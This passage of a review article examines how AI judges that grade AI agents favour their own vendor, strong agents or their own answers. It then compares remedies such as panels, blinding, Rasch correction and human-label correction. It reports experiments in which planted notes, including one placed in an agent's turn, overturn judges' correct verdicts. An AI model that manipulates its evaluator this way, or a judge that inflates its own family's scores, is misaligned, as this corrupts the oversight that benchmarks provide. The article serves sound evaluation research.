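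Across both kinds of task, GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations (about 90%) and 236 of GPT-4o's (68%). It cited this rule in 31.7% of its rejections of Claude's successes and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. If it had passed every conversation where it cited the rule, it would have rejected about 61% of Claude's successes, so the rule could account for the whole difference in rejection rates. The rule may explain less than that, because some of those conversations may have had other faults.

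The other judges' errors do not split by vendor either. GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, passed Claude's failures 19.3 points more often than GPT-4o's failures on the same tasks. The gap was 16.6 points for Gemini and 22.8 for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's judge was the most lenient toward Anthropic's agent, but only slightly more than judges from other vendors. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's verdicts also put Claude significantly ahead, by 12.2 points, when the database check showed a gap of 2.1 points that could easily be chance. The data cover only two agents, too few to separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effects of ability and working habits.

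GPT-6 Sol may have applied its instructions correctly in many of these cases. The judge and the database check measured different things, and switching to a judge from another vendor wouldn't change that. An evaluator has to decide whether breaking the rule should count as failure, then use a rubric and reference label that both reflect that decision.

### Expert labels for web agents

AgentRewardBench, an earlier study of this kind by Lù and colleagues (2025), compared the verdicts of 12 judges with those of human experts, who marked recorded runs of web agents as successes or failures. According to Li's summary, the judges tended to overestimate success, while rule-based checks underestimated it.

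Li reanalysed the verdicts of 14 AI evaluators and one rule-based evaluator on 1,106 of these runs, from four agents. All 15 evaluators marked failed runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful agent, as successful more often than other agents' failed runs on the same tasks, by an average of 5.0 points. They all did so less often for Llama 3.3 70B, the least successful agent, by an average of 6.7 points. These differences are in the same direction as in the coding study, but four agents are too few to establish a trend.

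The averages also help show whether judges favour their own family. One Claude judge passed Claude's failures 5.7 points more often than other agents' failures, but this is little evidence of family preference because it is barely above the 5.0-point average for all the evaluators. The Llama judge was harder on Llama's failures by 7.9 points, in line with every other judge. The only remaining sign of family preference is from one Qwen judge, which passed Qwen's successes 10.8 points more often than other agents' successes. Li ran 14 such comparisons, so one result of that kind could be chance.

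A judge's average accuracy can also overstate how useful it is for comparing two agents. Only tasks that one agent solves and the other fails affect the gap between their scores. On those tasks, the evaluators passed the failing agent's run 21.8% of the time, compared with 13.0% on tasks that both agents failed, although the failing runs in the first group may also include more mistaken labels.

### Close pairs and family preference in GAUGE

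In *GAUGE*, the test of customer-service agents, Bodhwani and colleagues used a program to check task success. They also had four AI judges, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, score each conversation from 1 to 7. The 25 agents came from 14 models by six vendors, with most models run at two temperature settings. Each judge's ranking of the agents matched their ranking by task success well, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.94.

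Easy comparisons account for much of those correlations. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 points, Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the worse agent less than 1% of the time. When they differed by less, it preferred the worse agent in 31% of 87 pairs (interval 11.6% to 50.0%), and GPT-5.5 did so in 39%. Random guessing would give 50%. When the success rates were within 5 points of each other, Opus preferred the worse agent 45% of the time.

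Some of these may not be the judge's mistakes. Most agents' success rates have a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the program's own results may put some of the closest pairs in the wrong order. The finding still matters for vendors' rankings, where the leading agents are often that close together.

The same-family difference of 0.75 points mentioned earlier comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with GPT-5.5. An older pair of judges, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, showed a difference of 0.67. Bodhwani and colleagues describe this as the Claude judge inflating Claude's scores. The judges' scores alone can't establish that, but the program's results can help. These are the average places of each vendor's agents among the 25, calculated from the published ranks:

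| Agents | By task success | By Opus 4.8 | By GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Claude agents | 5.5 | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| Three GPT agents | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both judges ranked the Claude agents lower, and the GPT agents higher, than their success rates warranted. Opus 4.8 gave the top three places to OpenAI's agents, ahead of every model in its own family. GPT-5.5's ranking of the Claude agents was further from the program's ranking than Opus 4.8's was. GPT-5.5 placed two Qwen agents above all six Claude agents, although both Qwen agents had success rates below 60% and four of the Claude agents succeeded at least 80% of the time.

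This suggests that much of the 0.75 comes from GPT-5.5 underrating Claude, and it gives little support to the idea that Opus overrated Claude. The evidence isn't conclusive, because ranks don't show how far apart the scores were, and the judges also scored quality of service, which the program doesn't measure.

The two judges' rankings were broadly similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but they differed near the top. The agent with the highest success rate, a version of Claude Opus 4.6, came fourth in Opus 4.8's ranking and ninth in GPT-5.5's. Bodhwani and colleagues' conclusion that the bias leaves the ranking intact therefore holds for the broad order but not for the top ranks.

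### Judges that can check the work

The judges in the coding study only read the patches, but judges can do much better when they can use tools to check the work. *AJ-Bench* compared judges' verdicts with reference labels for 516 agent runs, using the F1 score, which is high only if a judge passes most of the good work and little of the bad. Access to tools and the agent's environment raised GPT-5 mini's score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. With tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than any of the 13 judges tested without them, including Gemini 3 Pro at 75.1. An evaluator may therefore gain more by giving a judge tools and access to the environment than by switching to a judge from another vendor.

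*Grounded but Not Immune* tested whether such judges stick to the evidence they find. Each judge graded a run, then graded it again after reading a note claiming that an expert had reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The researchers wrote the note, and nothing in the run supported it. Across five datasets, the note overturned 38% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts, 28% of gpt-oss-120B's, 24% of Qwen3-235B's and 11% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached the database, then failed the run because the expert supposedly had.

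The closest test of whether an agent's own claims sway a judge put the note inside one of the agent's turns. Sonnet 4.6 had to mark which types of error a failed run contained. It marked 77% of the error types it had previously left blank when the note was in the judge's instructions, and 43% when the same note was in the agent's turn. The second effect is still large, but the note claimed an expert's authority, and an agent doesn't usually speak as an independent expert.

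Li tested how agents' real claims affect judges in a randomised experiment with 21 of the coding agents and 100 bugs. Each judge graded a patch without any message, with the agent's closing message about that patch, and with the same agent's message about another bug. Adding the matching message changed false acceptance by −1.5 points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol, none clearly different from zero. So ordinary closing messages don't explain why judges passed strong agents' failed patches so often. The experiment can't rule out an effect of a point or two, or a larger one when a judge reads the whole run.

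The two studies are compatible if judges defer mainly to whoever seems to have authority over the verdict. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, even a note attributed to an earlier AI judge led Sonnet to mark 38% of the remaining error types. Evaluators who show one judge's verdict to a second judge from another vendor should therefore not treat the second verdict as independent.

The study also has some evidence about self-judging, from the two datasets where Sonnet 4.6 graded its own runs. The researchers point out that Sonnet's correct verdicts on those runs were harder to overturn than those of Opus 4.7, a model from the same family. Sonnet's wrong verdicts were also harder to overturn. Its first verdict on its own runs was wrong 144 times, and a note pointing to the right answer changed only eight of them. On the other three datasets, such notes corrected 73 of Sonnet's 103 wrong verdicts.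 They also corrected 85 of Opus's 146 wrong verdicts on Sonnet's runs.

When judging its own work, Sonnet was therefore unusually unlikely to depart from its original conclusion, whether that conclusion was right or wrong. Self-preference could cause this, but so could misunderstanding the task in the same way when doing it and when judging it. Differences between the tasks in these two datasets and those in the other three may explain part of the contrast, but Opus's results on the same runs suggest that the tasks don't explain all of it.

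### Errors in the reference labels

Reference labels can also be wrong. Faulty patches sometimes pass software tests, and good ones sometimes fail because their error messages differ from the ones the tests check for. On AgentRewardBench, two experts who labelled the same 84 runs agreed on only 89.3% of them.

Tests that wrongly reject good patches could make judges look biased towards strong agents. Suppose the tests fail 100 patches from a weaker agent and 40 from a stronger one, and ten of each agent's failed patches are actually good. A perfect judge would pass those ten, so its false acceptance rate would appear to be 10% for the weaker agent and 25% for the stronger one.

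Li looked for this problem by having another model, GPT-5.5, review 489 patches. The model was given the maintainers' fix and the tests, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts. Among patches that failed the tests but that most judges had passed, it rated 23% correct. Among patches that passed the tests but that most judges had rejected, it rated 49% faulty. When the judges and the tests all agreed, its rating differed from theirs for only about 3% of patches.

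Many of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be errors in the tests. But GPT-5.5 did not dispute strong agents' failures more often than weak agents', and adjusting for its verdicts barely changed the relation between an agent's success rate and false acceptance. This makes faulty tests a less likely explanation for that relation but doesn't rule them out, because GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges, and it comes from the same vendor as two of them.

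Some reference labels come from AI models. In *AJ-Bench*, the labels for 27 of the 516 runs are majority votes by six models, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the benchmark also tests as judges. A judge can score well on those runs by making the same mistakes as the models that voted.

Human ratings can also be a poor standard if people rate the wrong thing. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate how satisfied a customer would be with 150 conversations. In 57.5% of the conversations they rated as satisfying, the agent had failed the customer's task, which is almost exactly the failure rate of the whole sample. AI judges matched the human ratings closely, with correlations of about 0.83 and 0.85. An evaluator who checked a judge against those ratings would have approved it without learning whether it could recognise a completed task.

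Li has prepared the 489 patches for two human reviewers to check without seeing the test results. The reviewers had not supplied any labels when the current version of the paper appeared.

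## Trials of remedies: panels, blinding and human labels

Experts rarely have time to label every run in a benchmark, so evaluators need ways to limit a judge's bias that take less of their time. Evaluators can change the judge, hide which agent did the work, adjust the scores afterwards, or pay experts to label a small sample. Researchers have tried all of these, and some bias usually remained.

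### When agents get different judges

Barring each judge from grading its own vendor's agent can separate equally good agents, as the earlier example with K-Bench's average scores showed. A smaller example also shows how to correct for this. Suppose vendors A, B and C each have one agent and one judge. The agents are equally good and no judge has a favourite, but judge B is a point stricter than judge A, and judge C is a point more lenient:

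| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | barred | 7 | 7 |
| Judge B | 6 | barred | 6 |
| Judge C | 8 | 8 | barred |
| Average | 7.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Agent B finishes a point ahead of agent C, because B escapes the strictest judge and C loses the most lenient one.

Using a single outside judge for every agent prevents this, since its severity affects all the scores alike, but no other judge offsets its mistakes. Giving every agent the same panel of judges also works. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) did this for ten models on 300 patient records, which required over 10,000 scores. Judges from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic scored every output without knowing which model had produced it, and the researchers averaged their three scores. The panel was consistently stricter than human experts, so the researchers calibrated it on 300 expert scores.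 If these were spread evenly, each model had only about 30, which is enough to correct the panel's general severity but too few to detect a modest bias towards one model.

An evaluator who wants to keep the ban can instead correct for differences in the judges' severity, provided the judges have graded some of the same agents. In the table, judge B scored agent C one point lower than judge A did, and judge C scored agent B one point higher than judge A did. Adding a point to B's scores and subtracting one from C's gives every agent a 7. Agent A provides a check, because judges B and C both graded it. Their scores differ by two points, as expected from the other two comparisons. If judge B had been unusually harsh on agent A, this check would have failed.

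The correction is impossible with only two vendors, because judge A would grade only agent B and judge B would grade only agent A. A low score could then mean either a strict judge or a weak agent.

Exam boards have the same problem with human markers, and psychologists developed the many-facet Rasch model to deal with it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies the model to scores that people and language models gave to summaries on a five-point scale. In slightly changed notation, it is

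$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)} = \theta_i - s_j - \delta_d - \tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary *i*, $s_j$ is the severity of judge *j*, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on dimension *d*, and $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to get from score *c* to the next one. If one judge is 1 unit more severe than another, the odds that it gives the higher of two neighbouring scores are lower by a factor of about 2.7. Unlike simple subtraction, the model doesn't assume that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

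Both methods give each judge a single severity for everyone it rates. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) warns that this may be unrealistic when a rater's bias differs between subjects, as it does with favouritism. In K-Bench, for example, Sol's score for Opus was still low after allowing for Sol's general severity. *Rating the Raters* (2026) recommends treating a poor fit as information about the raters or the items rather than adjusting it away. A judge that fits the model badly on one vendor's agents is therefore worth investigating.

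### What a panel adds

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for panels of judges from different vendors. It compared GPT-4, then the usual judge, with a panel of three small models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On factual questions, the judges saw a reference answer and decided whether the tested model's answer matched it.

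On three sets of such questions, the panel's agreement with human annotators (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its instructions, since its score on the first set rose to 0.73 when the researchers told it not to overthink. The panel also barely improved on its best member, Haiku, which scored 0.75 on the first set and slightly beat the panel on the third.

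The evidence on bias is more useful for rankings. The researchers compared the accuracy that each judge gave each model with the accuracy that humans gave it. On one set of harder questions, these differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge. A judge equally harsh to every model would have a standard deviation of zero, so this figure measures the errors that can change a ranking. On another set, each model that served as a judge got its most inflated score from itself.

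The panel was also seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4. Verga and colleagues worked at Cohere, which had models both on the panel and among those tested. Cohere's annotators also supplied the human labels, but they didn't know which model had written each answer, which reduces the concern that they favored Cohere's models.

A panel of different vendors' models helps less if its members make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli measured this with nine judges from seven model families. They read pairs of sentences and decided, for example, whether the second followed from the first. Kohli used 1,000 items from each of three datasets, with 100 human labels per item, and counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority. If *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors, then *n* judges are worth

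$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent votes. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Independent errors partly cancel when they are averaged, while shared errors remain.

On the main dataset *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. On a separate test in which judges chose the better of two answers, *r* was 0.44 and they were worth 1.99. Adding more judges would barely help, because on the main dataset five judges already provided 1.96 votes and the formula can't exceed 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

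The panel's accuracy on the main dataset was 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel whose members erred independently. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Weighting the judges by their accuracy hardly changed the results.

Choosing judges from different vendors didn't solve the problem. The average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different vendors, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each family was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than the full panel.

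Many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't share. But on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli tested short classification and preference tasks, so the figures may differ for agent runs. An evaluator would also need labels to find which single judge is best.

These results concern a panel's accuracy. A panel can be inaccurate and still dilute one judge's favouritism towards its own vendor, because the other judges don't share that preference even if they share other mistakes. In Pombal and colleagues' coding experiment, for instance, a majority vote greatly reduced but did not eliminate the excess false acceptance of GPT-5's work.

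Requiring unanimity is stricter. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies panels that accept a database query only if every judge does, and checks the queries by running them. Suppose three judges each pass 90% of good work and 30% of bad work. If their errors are independent, all three will pass only 2.7% of the bad work, but they will also pass just 73% of the good work. If they always err on the same runs, the panel will still pass 90% of good work and 30% of bad work, so the two extra judges add nothing. Unanimity also lets a biased judge veto rivals' work, as K-Bench's split votes show.

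### Hiding names and rewriting answers

Hiding an agent's name is easy and prevents a judge from reacting to the name, but leaves the writing style unchanged. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) also tried to disguise the style. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a reason for each answer. Each model then judged pairs of answers in both orders. The researchers kept only pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, and only verdicts that didn't change with the order.

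In pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was correct, a third-party model replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The judges then chose the correct answer more often. In a follow-up with four more judges, Kimi K2's accuracy on such pairs rose from 28.8% to 32.2%, so it still preferred its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. GLM-4.5-Air's accuracy rose from 60.6% to 63.9%.

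The researchers tested whether the synonyms had made the answers worse, which would also explain the result. They hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after the change, who found no difference in quality. The same edits had much less effect on judges that hadn't written the answer. These results are good evidence that small stylistic cues cause some of the preference.

Stronger disguise had the opposite effect. When each judge rewrote its rival's answer in its own style, it recognised its own answer more often and preferred it more strongly. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with. Blinding can't remove this preference, because a judge that got the question wrong will still rate its wrong answer as correct.

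Some of it may not be self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated this experiment with three judges and applied their proxy test. Only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers over those of other models, by 6.5 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did the opposite.

Disguising a judge's own answer can also make the judge less accurate. DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy fell by 2.8 points after the synonym change because it more often rejected its own correct answers. The experiment edited only the judge's answer, but a benchmark would have to edit every agent's work in the same way, which the researchers didn't test.

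Agents' runs are even harder to disguise. A rewriting model could alter a number that the judge needs to check against a spreadsheet, or improve a badly written report when clarity is part of the score. Removing names, vendor details and prices is safe. Rewriting is better used on a sample to test whether a judge's scores change when only the wording changes.

### Adjusting scores without human labels

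In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to correct judges by using the other judges as the standard. Ten models answered 500 prompts and judged one another's answers in pairs, producing 450,000 verdicts. Each judge's verdicts produced an Elo rating for every model. Under Elo, a rating system from chess, a win raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's, and both change more when the win is unexpected.

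UDA adds a small neural network that sets how much each verdict counts, based on how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same prompt. If a judge tends to prefer answers like its own, the network can give those wins less weight. The researchers trained it without human labels to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges.

They then tested the network on 100 new prompts that people had also judged. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81. But the plain average of the ten judges' original ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.89. An evaluator who already has ratings from all ten judges would do better to average them, so the network is mainly useful for improving a single judge's ratings.

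The method assumes that the consensus is close to the truth, which is plausible when the judges' biases run in opposite directions. On the original prompts, for example, one judge overrated its own answers by 90% and another underrated its own by 38%, relative to the other judges. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, the adjustment may reinforce it.

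In one of their tests, they removed the information about the judge's own answer. The adjusted judges then agreed with one another even more closely, but the judges' correlation with people fell to 0.51, worse than with no adjustment. An evaluator who looked only at agreement between judges would have chosen this version.

Another option is to change the question the judge answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) first looked for pairs of answers of equal quality, meaning that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored them within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured self-preference as how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. The results ranged from −23 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat,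 from the Chinese company Meituan, which chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%.

The researchers then had four judges with high self-preference choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The answer that won on most of these criteria won overall. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but much of that came from LongCat, whose self-preference fell by 70%. The average fall for the other three judges was less than 20%.

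This change is easy to make because it affects only the instructions, and the judges remained about as good at spotting clearly better answers. It's less certain that splitting the verdict caused the improvement. The paper describes the original method both as a direct choice between two answers and as separate scoring of each, so more than one thing may have changed. Yang and colleagues also didn't separate self-preference from family preference, so their results can't show whether the new instructions would reduce a judge's preference for its vendor's other models.

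### Correcting a score with a few human labels

Human labels can correct a judge's average even if nobody knows why the judge is wrong. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for prediction-powered inference, the correction that the International Network suggests:

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_i - Y_i)$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs, *m* is the number of labelled runs, and $\hat{Y}_i$ and $Y_i$ are the judge's and the expert's verdicts on run *i*, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the labelled runs are a random sample and the labels are right, the estimate is correct on average for any sample size. If they all come from the agent whose score is being corrected, the subtraction removes favouritism along with the judge's other errors.

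A careless judge adds noise, however, and can make the corrected estimate less precise than the experts' labels alone. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refinement that avoids this:

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y} + \lambda\,(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the experts' pass rate on the labelled runs and $\hat{p}_{\text{lab}}$ is the judge's pass rate on the same runs. The bracket shows whether the labelled sample was easier or harder than the rest, according to the judge. The weight λ sets how much to trust the judge's comparison, and is zero if the judge is useless.

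The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. With an unlimited number of judged runs, it reduces the variance of the estimate from $\sigma^2/m$ to $(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the experts' verdicts. Each expert label is therefore worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels without a judge. If ρ is 0.6, that is 1/0.64, or 1.56, so 100 labels are worth at most 156. With 900 unlabelled runs instead of an unlimited number, they are worth about 148.

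Judges of agents' work can do much worse than that. In Li's coding study, GPT-6 Sol typically passed 77.8% of good patches and 40.0% of bad ones. For an agent that succeeds on 60% of its tasks, these rates give a ρ of about 0.38, so 100 expert labels combined with the judge's verdicts would be worth at most about 117 labels alone. The judge would save little expert time, although the labels would still remove its bias.

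Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a more general limit. If the judge is no better at the task than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can save more than half the labels. They found even smaller savings in practice. This is discouraging for benchmarks of the newest agents, because few judges are more capable than the models under test.

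Comparing two agents with similar success rates takes many expert labels. Suppose each agent succeeds on about half its runs and ρ is 0.6. Experts would have to label about 490 runs per agent to get a 95% confidence interval of ±5 points for the difference in success rates, even if the AI judge graded an unlimited number of runs. Using the same tasks for both agents can reduce that number if the agents tend to succeed and fail on the same ones.

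Correcting one agent's score with another agent's error rates made nearly every comparison worse in Li's coding study. Fiedler found the same problem on a set of biology questions with known answers, where Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. These were the results with Mistral Large, from a third vendor, as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
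|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected separately for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Mistral Large could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its true acceptance rate minus its false acceptance rate, *J*, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates made Qwen's mistaken lead much larger. Using separate labels for each model restored the right order but still overstated Gemma's lead, so correction can't replace a competent judge. Favouritism probably doesn't explain the original error, because Gemma 4 31B, a judge from Gemma's own family, also put Qwen ahead, by 11.5 points.

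### An order of work and what to publish

The cheap steps should come first, and the most important decisions should come before anyone sees a ranking:

1. Have a program check whatever it can, and settle in the rubric what counts as failure.
2. Choose one outside judge, or one fixed panel, to grade every agent. If a ban on same-vendor judges makes this impossible, make sure that the judges overlap enough to correct for severity.
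3. Remove names and other clues to the vendor, give the judge access to the evidence, and ask narrow questions.
4. Have experts label a random sample of every agent's runs, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Replace any judge that can't separate good work from bad.
5. Grade all the runs, then correct each agent's score with that agent's own labels.
6. Recalculate the ranking without each judge in turn.

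If the budget covers only a few human labels, the evaluator should use them on the agents whose ranking matters most, with a separate random sample of runs for each agent. Extra labels on runs where the judges disagree can help explain the disagreement, but the evaluator can't pool them with the random samples as if those runs were typical.

Fiedler gives a checklist for reporting scores from AI judges. Extended to comparisons between vendors, it would have an evaluator publish:

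- the exact version, instructions and settings of each judge, the rule for combining verdicts, and who chose them and when;
- which agents each judge is related to, including any known shared base model or teacher;
- each judge's uncorrected average for each agent, and the ranking with each judge left out;
- the number of human labels per agent, how the evaluator chose the runs, and how often the labellers agreed;
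- the judge's true and false acceptance for each agent, and the difference in *J* between agents, all with confidence intervals;
- whether the final scores are corrected and by what method, and whether their intervals allow for the choice of tasks, the limited number of labels and changes in the judge's verdicts when it repeats them.

When these figures look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result. If two agents swap ranks when one judge is removed from the panel, and the labels don't show which agent is better, the evaluator should report their order as unresolved.
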